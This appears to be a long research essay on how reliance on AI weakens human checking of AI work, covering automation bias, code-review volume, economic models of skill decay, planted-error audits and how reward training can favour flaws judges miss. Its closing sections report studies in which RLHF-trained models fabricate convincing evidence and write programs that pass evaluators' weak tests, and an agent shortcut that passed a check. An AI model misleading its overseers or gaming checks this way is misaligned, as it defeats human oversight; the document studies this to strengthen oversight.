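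The experiment lasted about an hour, whereas expertise takes years to build. Participants got a flat fee and instructions to finish as quickly as they could, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job. They were also not beginners at coding. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior. The AI assistant was GPT-4o, an old model that people had to question in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents, which need less human involvement, to harm learning more, but they did not test any.

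In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite a stricter warning. These were paid online workers with no stake in learning the library, so the figures may not apply to employees. Still, the results suggest that employers who want staff to practise without AI may need to do more than tell them to.

Effects over months or years are harder to measure. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares students' marks on assignments, for which they could use AI, with their marks in supervised exams without it. The assignment marks were much higher. But exams also differ from assignments in format, stakes and timing, so the gap doesn't show how much AI affected the students' learning. Randomized trials, such as one in school mathematics, can avoid this problem.

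### From bowels and code to AI safety

No study appears to have measured whether people who rely on AI become worse at judging whether an AI system is safe. Such a study would be harder to do than the colonoscopy studies. When a doctor removes a growth, a laboratory can confirm what it was, and there is a standard way to score the doctor's performance over hundreds of patients. There is no equivalent score for how well a researcher judges safety claims, so that judgement could decline without any measurement showing it.

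Safety research is also a young field, so few people have decades of skill to lose. The greater danger is probably that newcomers never acquire it, which makes the programming experiment the closer comparison. A new researcher who has an AI system write a test for dishonesty, fix the bugs and summarise the results could finish a respectable piece of work without learning any of the ways such a test can mislead. This is a guess, since the experiment covered only an hour's work with one library. She might instead use the time she saved to study more tests than she could have built by hand.

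More generally, Gan and Gan point out that the existing studies do not show that changing how much people practise affects how well they can later check work on their own, or how long retraining would take. To find out, they propose that organisations record which tasks each person still does without AI and test the same people repeatedly.

### Skills that nobody misses

New technology has made many skills obsolete, and people have rarely wanted them back. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, cites archers, who lost their work to gunpowder, and scribes, who lost theirs to the printing press. Many adults do little mental arithmetic now that they have calculators, and their sums are probably more accurate. Perhaps the ability to judge AI work will be another skill that people can do without.

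A person who cannot recognise a misleading safety test also cannot tell whether an AI system designs safety tests well. This skill is unlike archery, which nobody needs in order to see whether a gun hits its target. If people give up the skill of evaluating safety tests too early, they will not be able to discover their mistake.

Calculators are a weak counterexample to the concern that people lose the ability to check a machine when they stop practicing the skill it replaces. Engineers can test a calculator thoroughly before anyone relies on it, and one that multiplies 83 by 97 correctly today will do so tomorrow, whether or not someone is checking. People have also kept enough arithmetic to notice many mistakes. Someone who can't work out 83 × 97 in her head can still see that the answer should be near 8,000 and end in 1. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted in a Communications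 of the ACM article, thinks people must keep some core literacy in areas that matter, and the article includes verifying a calculation among the skills that society might treat as non-negotiable.

This reply applies only to the skills that checking requires. A doctor who reviews scans, for example, may not need to remember how to develop film. Nor does everyone need to be able to check AI, just as most people rely on engineers to inspect bridges. But the specialists who would check AI for everyone else are often heavy users of it themselves. At Anthropic, the people who would have to notice a fault in the next model now have Claude write most of their code.

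One could still argue that losing even this skill would be harmless once something else can check AI as reliably as engineers can test a calculator. The obvious candidate is another AI system, which would have to catch the faults the first one misses.

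## Why people accept AI answers they are able to check

Until AI systems can check one another that reliably, people have to do much of the checking, and they may not use the skill even if they have it. The Polish endoscopists may be an example, if they still knew how to find adenomas but looked less carefully when the AI was off. People can miss the same faults whether they have lost a skill or aren't using it, but the remedies differ. Practice helps a programmer who has forgotten how to spot a bug, but not one who could spot it and approves the change without opening the file.

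An organisation can test whether reviewers miss errors because they lack the skill to catch them or because they aren't using it. It can plant errors in ordinary work and in a test where reviewers know there is something to find. A reviewer who catches the errors only in the test has the skill but isn't using it in ordinary work.

### Automation bias

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into commission errors (following wrong advice despite contrary evidence) and omission errors (missing what the system did not flag). If an AI grader marks an honest answer as a lie and a member of the release team copies the mark into the report, she has made a commission error. If the grader fails to flag a lie and she never opens the transcript, she has made an omission error, which is harder to notice because there was no advice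 to disagree with.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of how people work with automated systems and decision aids. It found automation bias in both experts and novices, and neither training nor instructions had prevented it. The review predates chatbots, and training could still reduce the bias.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which experience did help. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

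In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of reasoning questions that tend to have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, although quick arithmetic shows that the total would then be $1.20. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

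Across three experiments with 1,372 people, participants consulted a chatbot on more than half of the questions. They accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to an excerpt from Ars Technica's *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* gives an acceptance rate of 80%. But some people who accepted a wrong answer would have got the question wrong anyway, so comparing them with people who had no chatbot is a better measure of unused skill. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong. So a good number of people gave wrong answers to questions they could have got right on their own.

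Using the chatbot also made participants more confident, even after errors, and those who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt its wrong answers. The link with trust is a correlation. Shaw and Nave also inferred a lack of scrutiny from participants' answers, which is less direct than measuring how long they spent checking. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback on each question did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, reports that people also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

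Results from real clinics are more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. Researchers could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not. But this comparison doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

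### Losing attention and losing track

In these experiments, people judged one case at a time. But much of oversight consists of watching a system that nearly always works, and people are bad at this. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth describes how attention weakens over long periods of monitoring, especially when the system is reliable. He also describes the opposite problem, in which people are exhausted by having too much AI output to evaluate. He cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers, in which those who did a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. The same person can face both problems in one day.

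Parasuraman and Manzey found that people become complacent about automation when they have other tasks to attend to, and that they do not overcome this through practice alone. A programmer who fixes one program while AI agents work on three others is in roughly the same position.

People who only watch can also lose track of the situation. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 stopped working at high altitude. The pilot put the aircraft into a stall, and the crew misread the instruments. Hallsworth attributes this to skills the pilots hadn't used for years, but they also had to work out what was happening on a flight that the autopilot had been handling. Someone who has spent an hour approving an agent's actions faces a similar problem. To judge the next action, she has to know which files the agent has changed and the assumptions behind those changes, and she may not know this even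 if she has all the skill she needs.

### More code than reviewers can read

The best evidence on volume comes from a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the company accepts, or "merges", them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among those active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, slightly more than double.

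The company's total rose even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing rose only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, people still commented on about two-thirds more of them than before. But the number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, and approved without comment about twice as many as before.

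Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that the company merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. This is almost no evidence about the quality of review, because reviewers who approved everything would also produce a high merge rate. The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, is more informative, and it fell slightly. If careless reviewers had approved many changes that broke the product, the revert rate would probably have risen.

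But a developer reverts a change only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo it. Undiscovered security holes don't affect the revert rate, and neither does working code that nobody understands. He and his colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality and say they cannot rule out other harms.

A flat revert rate also can't show who is catching the faults. Suppose that 10 in every 100 changes have a serious fault and human reviewers catch six, so four get through. If the humans later catch only two but AI reviewers catch another four, four still get through and the revert rate stays the same, even though the humans are catching a third as many faults as before. This may be fine as long as the AI reviewers work.

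Reviewers at the company do not seem to have especially trusted AI-written code. They left about 9% more comments on it than on the same developer's other pull requests, after adjusting for size. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) similarly reports that pull requests from AI agents merged faster than human ones on average, but that those from four of the five agents drew more comments. The amount of code to review seems instead to make people review all of it less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, across 224 organisations, mostly AI developers, human comments per 1,000 lines fell for both AI-written and other pull requests. Some of that decline could be because the code had become wordier. At the company that He and colleagues studied, some of the decline in human review was also deliberate, because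 managers began letting AI approve certain changes automatically.

### Auditing, monitoring and steering an agent

A person using an AI agent may need to check every step, not just the result. Passi and Singh identify three ways of doing this in their fieldwork for Data & Society, a research institute. The biologists they observed run agents on standard laboratory tasks and examine the records afterwards, so the fieldwork provides more evidence about checking finished work than about watching agents live.

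Post-hoc auditing means checking work after it is finished. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used only one fly. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the test's accepted range. The lead researcher easily recognised the shortcut once the team examined how the agent had worked, but they had seen no reason to do so from the answer alone.

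The main limit on auditing is the time it takes. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The record is 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

Real-time monitoring means watching the agent while there is still time to stop it. The lead researcher showed how a well-chosen signal can make this easier. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a simple plot of their positions shows at a glance whether the analysis has gone badly wrong. But the plot can still look plausible when the agent has attached every label to the wrong video frame. An agent can make this mistake by mixing up the programming languages Python, which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one. Live monitoring also gives people less time to think, because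 the agent keeps working while they read.

A user steers an agent before it starts, by restricting which files it may open, requiring it to ask permission for certain actions, or breaking the task into steps. These measures prevent only the failures she thinks of. An instruction to average each fly separately would probably have stopped the shortcut, but somebody would have had to foresee that the agent might do otherwise.

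### When it is reasonable not to check

Most of this behaviour is arguably sensible. If an AI system is usually right, people who accept its answers will save time and often do better than they would alone. Shaw and Nave's results partly support this. Access to the chatbot raised scores by 25 points when it was right and lowered them by 15 when it was wrong, so it would raise a person's average score as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. Accepting a planted error is therefore not proof of irrationality, since a person can sensibly stop checking a system that is right 99% of the time and will then accept all of its mistakes.

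People also adjust how much they use AI based on the errors they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI diagram-drawing tool that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. Those who saw more errors used it less.

Reliance is rational when a check would cost more than it is expected to save, and it becomes overreliance when the check would have been worth making. But this depends on whose losses count. The expected value of a check is

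value = P(serious error) × P(check catches it) × loss avoided

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful check takes $50 worth of a reviewer's time and catches half of serious errors. An error that gets through costs the reviewer $1,000, in embarrassment and extra work, but costs everyone affected $100,000 in total.

| Chance of a serious error | Value of a check to the reviewer | Value to everyone | Who gains from a $50 check? |
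|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $100 | $10,000 | The reviewer and everyone |
| 5% | $25 | $2,500 | Everyone, but not the reviewer |
| 1% | $5 | $500 | Everyone, but not the reviewer |
| 0.05% | $0.25 | $25 | Nobody |

Checking stops being worthwhile for the reviewer once the chance of an error falls below 10%, but it remains worthwhile for everyone collectively until the chance falls below 0.1%. Between these points, a self-interested reviewer will skip checks that other people need her to make. Better AI can move a task into this range, and it has to become a hundred times more reliable to move the task out again. Hallsworth mentions a paper on a related paradox, in which supervision becomes more expensive as AI becomes more accurate. This is presumably because people need a bigger reward to keep looking for errors they rarely find.

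The calculation also assumes that the reviewer knows how often the AI is wrong. The radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which is a weaker reason to trust the next one than it seems, because a system that is wrong one time in five would get its first ten right about 11% of the time. Someone who rarely checks learns even less about the error rate because she doesn't see most of the errors, so her trust can grow just because she has stopped checking.

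Employers could have reviewers check a random sample thoroughly, and some interfaces prompt people to think before they accept an answer. Random checks give a good estimate of how often ordinary errors occur. They are much less useful for finding a fault that appears once in 100,000 outputs, or errors in work that training has shaped to pass review.

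## Why organisations let their checking skill run down

A reviewer who skips checks today can resume them tomorrow if she still has the skill. Whether she will still have it in five years depends largely on her employer, which decides how much routine checking and training its staff do. An employer might let the skill decline through carelessness, but Gan and Gan show that it might also do so after carefully counting every cost, including all the harm from missed errors.

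Their example is a company whose staff must check software changes themselves whenever its automated checker breaks down. Keeping them in practice costs money because people check more slowly than the machine, so the company has to decide how much practice to pay for.

### Hits and false alarms

The share of faults a reviewer catches is a poor measure of her ability, because she could catch all of them by rejecting everything. Signal detection theory therefore uses both her hit rate (the share of faulty changes she flags) and her false-alarm rate (the share of sound changes she flags).

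The theory assumes that every change gives her some impression of how suspicious it is. Faulty changes look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and she flags whatever falls above a cutoff. If she lowers the cutoff, she catches more faults and raises more false alarms, although she is no better at telling the two groups apart. The index d′ (pronounced "d prime") measures how well she can do that:

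d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who flags 50% of faulty changes and 5% of sound ones has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. If she becomes warier and flags 79% of faulty changes and 20% of sound ones, her d′ is still about 1.65. A reviewer who guesses at random flags faulty and sound changes equally often, so her d′ is zero.

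*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the same two rates to study people whose first answer differs from an AI's. Accepting correct advice counts as a hit, and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm.

### A better checker makes skill worth less

Suppose two equally good reviewers each give a change a suspicion score, and their mistakes are unrelated. Adding the scores doubles the average gap between faulty and sound changes. The random error grows only by a factor of √2, because some of the mistakes cancel out. Their combined d′ is therefore √2 times as large as either reviewer's own, and its square is twice as large. This is why independent evidence adds up in d′²:

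total d′² = d′² from basic evidence + d′² from expertise + d′² from the checker

In Gan and Gan's illustration, basic evidence contributes 0.25, which would let an untrained person catch about 13% of faults at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Now take a team with enough expertise to bring its d′² to 2.71 without the checker. The formula shows how much one more unit of expertise would help this team, depending on which checker it has:

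| Checker (its own d′²) | Faults caught now | With one more unit of expertise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 61.1% | 11 points |
| Weak (2.25) | 72.0% | 78.7% | 6.7 points |
| Medium (6.25) | 91.1% | 93.5% | 2.3 points |
| Strong (16) | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 points |

The extra expertise costs the same in every row. It catches about 110 more faults in every 1,000 when there is no checker, but only about one more with the strong checker, so a company that has the strong checker has much less reason to pay for the expertise.

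Gan and Gan then let the company choose how much practice and training to provide in each period. They assume that 15% of expertise fades each period, and that the checker is down 20% of the time, usually for several periods in a row. The company wants the lowest total cost, and it bears all the harm from missed faults. After a long spell in which the checker has worked, the results are as follows:

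| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Caught while checker works | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model with invented parameters, and nobody has measured them in a real company. They show that this outcome is possible without anyone being foolish. The company with the strong checker knows its staff are losing their skill, but accepts this because the checker usually works and the company can start rebuilding their skill once it fails. Over a long period, this company misses 8.8% of faults, compared with 15.0% for the company with the weak checker. During interruptions, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%.

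If faults arrive at a steady rate and each does limited damage, the company with the strong checker has made a good choice. That choice looks much worse if faults arrive mainly during interruptions. For example, a software change might disable the checker and introduce new faults at the same time. An attacker would also prefer to strike just after the checker fails, when staff would miss 78.5% of faults.

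### Does skill matter while the checker works?

The result depends on people adding their own evidence while the checker is running. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) instead models a firm whose AI does a job better than its workers, so the firm needs their skill only when the AI fails. The paper separates the AI's capability (how good its work is when it functions) from its reliability (how often it functions).

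In their basic model, which has a single employer, greater future AI capability doesn't change how much skill the firm preserves, because workers will have to do the job without the AI just as often. Greater reliability makes the firm preserve less skill. In Gan and Gan's model, by contrast, a more informative checker reduces investment in skill even if it breaks down as often as the old one. Researchers could test this prediction by following teams that get a better checker with the same rate of breakdowns.

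Neither assumption fits all AI oversight. A person who reviews code alongside an AI reviewer can add evidence, as Gan and Gan assume. But at the software company that He and colleagues studied, about a third of code changes had no human reviewer after the push to double output. People check those changes only if something goes wrong, which is closer to what Singh and colleagues assume.

Singh and colleagues also calculate how much work must pass through a person to keep her skill steady:

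share needed = γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the chance that the AI fails, γ is how fast skill fades and φ is how fast people learn. With the values they use in one example (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), an AI that fails 45% of the time requires people to handle 57% of the work. If it fails 10% of the time, they must handle 86%, and if it fails 1% of the time, 98%. With fewer failures to learn from, people need to be involved in more of the work just to stay as good as they are.

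People may also learn by checking answers that turn out to be right. *The Institutional Window* (2026), which uses a similar model, calculates that radiologists would have to work on 92% of cases if they learned only from failures. If they also learned from checking correct output, but half as fast, the figure would fall to 67%. The paper argues that people probably learn little from correct output, citing the experiment in which wrong suggestions misled radiologists. But that experiment measured how far people followed a suggestion on the spot, which is weak evidence of how much they learn over months of checking.

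A better tool can also make expertise more valuable, as when only an expert can interpret its results. This can happen even in Gan and Gan's model if the company requires a false alarm rate below about 2.3% and catches fewer than half of the faults. A little evidence is then rarely enough to justify flagging a change, but it can bring the reviewer close enough that further evidence would justify it. If the checker already catches at least half of the faults with only basic evidence, improving it still lowers the investment in skill.

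Gan and Gan assume everyone knows when the checker has failed, which is a more serious limitation for AI safety. The company with the strong checker recovers most of its ability within ten periods because it starts retraining at once. If an AI checker stopped noticing one kind of fault and nobody realised, the company would have no reason to start retraining. The model also covers only one specified kind of error.

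### Retraining takes time

If a company lets its skill fade and retrains people only when it has to, the new training won't help with decisions made before it takes effect. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, a company needs a skill level of 1 to meet its target, and 10% of its skill fades each period. Training that starts when the checker fails takes four periods to have any effect, so the company has to make four decisions with the skill it already has.

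If it starts at exactly 1, its skill is high enough for the first decision but falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 for the next three. To have 1 left at the fourth decision, it must start with

1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

or about 37% more than the target. If training took eight periods, it would need to start with 1 / 0.9⁷, or about 2.09.

The company can start with less skill if trainees are due to finish, if it can hire qualified people quickly, or if staff regain skill by checking work during the interruption. It needs more if experienced people are likely to leave. Gan and Gan also describe ways to reduce the need for human skill, such as keeping a second checker, delaying decisions or suspending the service. Reviewers can catch more faults by being more suspicious. If the company with the strong checker accepted false alarms on 20% of sound changes instead of 5%, its staff would catch 50.6% of faults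 when the checker first failed, up from 21.5%.

### When others bear the losses

So far we have assumed that the company pays for all the harm caused by the faults it misses. In practice, much of the harm from a faulty AI system could fall on its users, or on people who never used it. In Gan and Gan's illustration, a company that has the medium checker and bears only 30% of the harm lets its expertise fall from 2.46 to 0.57. It then catches 23% of faults when the checker first fails, down from 50%. If the company bears less than about 3.4% of the harm in this example, it never invests in skill.

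Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a broader version of this argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They expect AI to do more and more work that people lack the resources to verify, and firms to use it anyway because they keep the gains while others bear part of the risk. Firms that automate junior jobs also stop training the people who would have become expert checkers.

Other employers can also benefit from a firm's training, because people take their skills with them when they change jobs. In one of Singh and colleagues' numerical examples, two identical firms compete for the same workers. One keeps its workers fully involved and builds their skill, while the other leaves the work to AI. The second firm earns more per worker, 7.732 against 7.465, because it can later hire people the first firm trained. An AI company that trained safety reviewers would face the same problem if its rivals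 kept hiring them away.

However, workers may choose an employer partly for the skills they will gain there. Singh and colleagues find that if workers care enough about this, competition for them can give firms a reason to keep people involved. Firms have the strongest reason to involve workers who are already almost as good as the AI, so this may do little for beginners.

A manager can also ignore losses that come after she leaves. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), Caosun and Aral modelled how AI can leave workers worse off over their lifetimes when whoever decides how much AI to use plans less far ahead than the workers do.

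Companies would have more reason to preserve skill if they were liable for more of the harm. Insurance could weaken that effect if a company with unpractised reviewers paid the same premium as one with good reviewers. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) argues that more AI liability insurance will not help buyers identify companies that have kept their skill unless insurers inspect how people actually work with the AI.

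Spending more on checking does not always help. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that can pay for verification, which gives their AI agents less incentive to divert computing power to unauthorised tasks. When every firm does this, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which partly restores the agents' incentive to divert. People are not necessarily better off, although they can be if firms pay for the verification by buying slightly less AI capacity. However, Pinter models control over agents and does not consider how human skill fades.

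### Guaranteeing a minimum

A company that bears all the harm may still have too little skill for an emergency, because minimising expected cost gives little weight to unlikely events. If the checker fails less often, the company has less reason to prepare for failures. But if it had promised to catch at least half of all faults whenever the checker failed, it would have to prepare just as well as before.

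Gan and Gan calculate how much that promise adds to a company's costs. It adds nothing for companies with the weak and medium checkers, because they already keep enough skill. For the company with the strong checker, it raises costs by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period. This is still well below the 1.203 for the company with the medium checker, so a company could switch from the medium checker to the strong one, keep the promise, and still lower its costs.

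With a guarantee, a company also doesn't need to estimate how often rare interruptions will happen, which it can seldom learn from its own history. But a strict guarantee, such as catching 99% of faults without the checker at a false-alarm rate of 5%, would take 6.3 times as much expertise as the company with the medium checker holds. For faults that could be catastrophic, stopping work until the checker is back may be more realistic.

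### Rules that require practice

Nuclear regulators already set minimum levels of practice. *Subpart F—Licenses* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires an operator at a US power reactor to do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to normal duties.

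Ordinary shifts give operators little practice for emergencies, so every year they must also rehearse events that apply to their plant, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power. They can do this on a simulator, and they take an operating test each year to check whether the practice has kept them competent.

Airline pilots have a simpler rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days, and simulator flights can count. A pilot who falls short must make three more under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. But the rule doesn't require any set amount of this flying to be done by hand. Gan and Gan note that the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged more manual flying in 2013, but government auditors found in 2016 that the agency was not in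 a good position to know how often pilots flew manually.

Gan and Gan suggest that organisations using AI checkers could copy the main parts of the reactor rules. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of checking without AI, take regular tests without it, and work under supervision for a while if they fell below the minimum. The amount of practice would depend on how well they needed to detect a given fault, since hours alone do not guarantee skill. The European Union's AI Act requires that people with the necessary competence and training oversee high-risk systems, but it doesn't specify how they should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

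### Tests with planted errors

To set such a minimum, an organisation has to measure how well its people detect faults, but serious faults may be too rare to provide enough cases. Gan and Gan propose planting known errors in work that has already been verified. Reviewers would examine a mix of faulty and clean cases, sometimes with the AI checker and sometimes without it. The clean cases would reveal false alarms.

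The same test shows how well people use the checker. Suppose a team scores a d′² of 2.71 alone and 8.96 with the checker, a gain of 6.25. If the checker also scores 6.25 by itself on these cases, the team is using all the evidence the checker provides. If the gain were only 4, the team's evidence might overlap with the checker's, or people might be deferring to the checker and ignoring their own evidence. Retesting the checker alone on recent work could also reveal that it no longer detects some kinds of fault.

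These tests have to be large. With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, the standard error of d′² is about 0.8 for a team like this one. That is small enough to distinguish 2.71 from the 8.56 needed to catch 90% of faults, but far too large to detect the 0.37 that the team would lose in one period without practice. Organisations would need to pool results across many people or wait longer between tests.

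Gan and Gan suggest finding out whether a checker causes skill to decline by giving it to teams in a random order and periodically testing how well everyone does without it. A separate randomised training programme could show whether exercises can replace the lost practice. They cite some evidence from medical education that simulation with deliberate practice can teach particular skills better than traditional clinical training.

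In AI safety, testers could plant errors such as a sign error in an analysis, an unsuitable statistical test, or test questions that had leaked into a model's training data. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) did something similar to test AI reviewers, planting 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A safety report that left out a test would contain the same kind of error.

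Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the results cannot show how much of the best system's success came from flagging more things. It is also unclear how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. Any test of this kind has that problem, because a team can be good at finding the kinds of errors its testers planted and still miss others.

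## Why faulty AI work can look right to its judges

Training an AI system can favour errors that reviewers tend to overlook, whereas nothing favoured such errors when Litvak planted mistakes in psychology papers. During training, developers reward a model for outputs that a judge (a person, a computer test or another AI system) approves, which makes those kinds of output more common. Flaws that the judge notices become rarer, but work with flaws that the judge misses earns the same reward as good work, so those flaws persist.

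Faulty AI work can look right even if nobody, including the AI, intends it to. A fruit grower who keeps only the trees with the best-looking apples may end up with apples that have no flavor. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about AI agents that do safety research. They assume that the agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) but still expect the agents' mistakes to cluster where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

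### How much flawed work gets through

Suppose an AI system produces 100 outputs, of which 30 are flawed, and a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the 70 good ones. On average, she accepts 66.5 good outputs. If she catches 80% of the flawed ones, she also accepts 6 flawed outputs, which make up 8% of the 72.5 she accepts in total. If she catches only 40%, she accepts 18 flawed outputs, and their share rises to 21%.

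This count treats the AI's output as fixed, but training changes it. Suppose the 30 flawed outputs come from tasks that the model cannot yet do. The judge accepts 5% of the obvious failures and 80% of the convincing ones. At first, 24 of the failures are obvious and 6 are convincing, so she catches 80% of them overall.

Suppose each round of training makes a kind of failure more or less common in proportion to how often the judge approves it. She approves convincing failures 16 times as often as obvious ones, so each round multiplies the ratio of convincing to obvious failures by 16. The ratio starts at 1 to 4 and rises to 4 to 1 after one round and 64 to 1 after two.

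| Rounds of training | Correct outputs | Outputs accepted | Flaws caught | Accepted work that is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 72.5% | 80% | 8% |
| 1 | 70% | 86% | 35% | 23% |
| 2 | 70% | 90% | 21% | 26% |

The developer sees approval rise from 72.5% to 90% and may well conclude that the model has improved, but it still does the same number of tasks correctly. The judge hasn't lost any skill. If her employer tested her with planted errors in the original mix, she would still catch 80% of them, nearly four times the share she catches in the model's real work.

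Actual training is more gradual than this, and the example assumes that the model cannot learn to do the 30 tasks properly and that the judge's mistakes follow a pattern. If the model could learn them, correct work would gradually replace convincing failures, because the judge accepts 95% of correct work and only 80% of convincing failures. If the judge missed flaws at random, say because she was tired, no kind of failure would have an advantage, and the share of flawed work would stay at 8%. So the problem should be worst when the model can't do a task and the judge has a consistent blind spot.

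### Training that made models more convincing

The standard way to train a model on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a sample of the model's outputs, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. The developers then train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how RLHF affects human judges. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The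 evaluators saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
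| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they were not putting in less effort.

In the programming task, the reward had the same blind spot as the evaluators. A pilot study had found that evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. The resulting programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on tests even more, and wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's full set of tests. In the question task, the trained models made up more believable evidence and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through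 an argument.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write bad code, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model, perhaps because that model contained no deliberate deception.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found problems in the experiment's code. During training, it cut each passage to 482 tokens (the word fragments that models process), although the average passage has about 5,000. The model therefore lacked the text it needed to answer most questions, and in their reruns it nearly always picked the same answer letter. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could only reward an argument for how it sounded.

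Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the two question settings with full passages and a newer model that reasoned before it answered. This time accuracy rose along with the reward, but they did not repeat the human evaluation. When they restored the cuts in their new version, accuracy was much lower but still did not fall during training, so the cuts alone cannot explain the original result. In the programming task, the code had cut off only about 30% of the problem descriptions, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such issues accounted for most of the effect there. Wen and colleagues replied that withholding the passage from the reward model was realistic, because people in a hurry can't read long articles either.

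The cuts made most questions impossible for the model to answer correctly, so it could gain approval only by sounding right. Once the model could read the passage, being right was a better way to gain approval. On this reading, the experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary training makes models misleading. It provides better evidence about what happens when a model can't do a task and its judge can't tell. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

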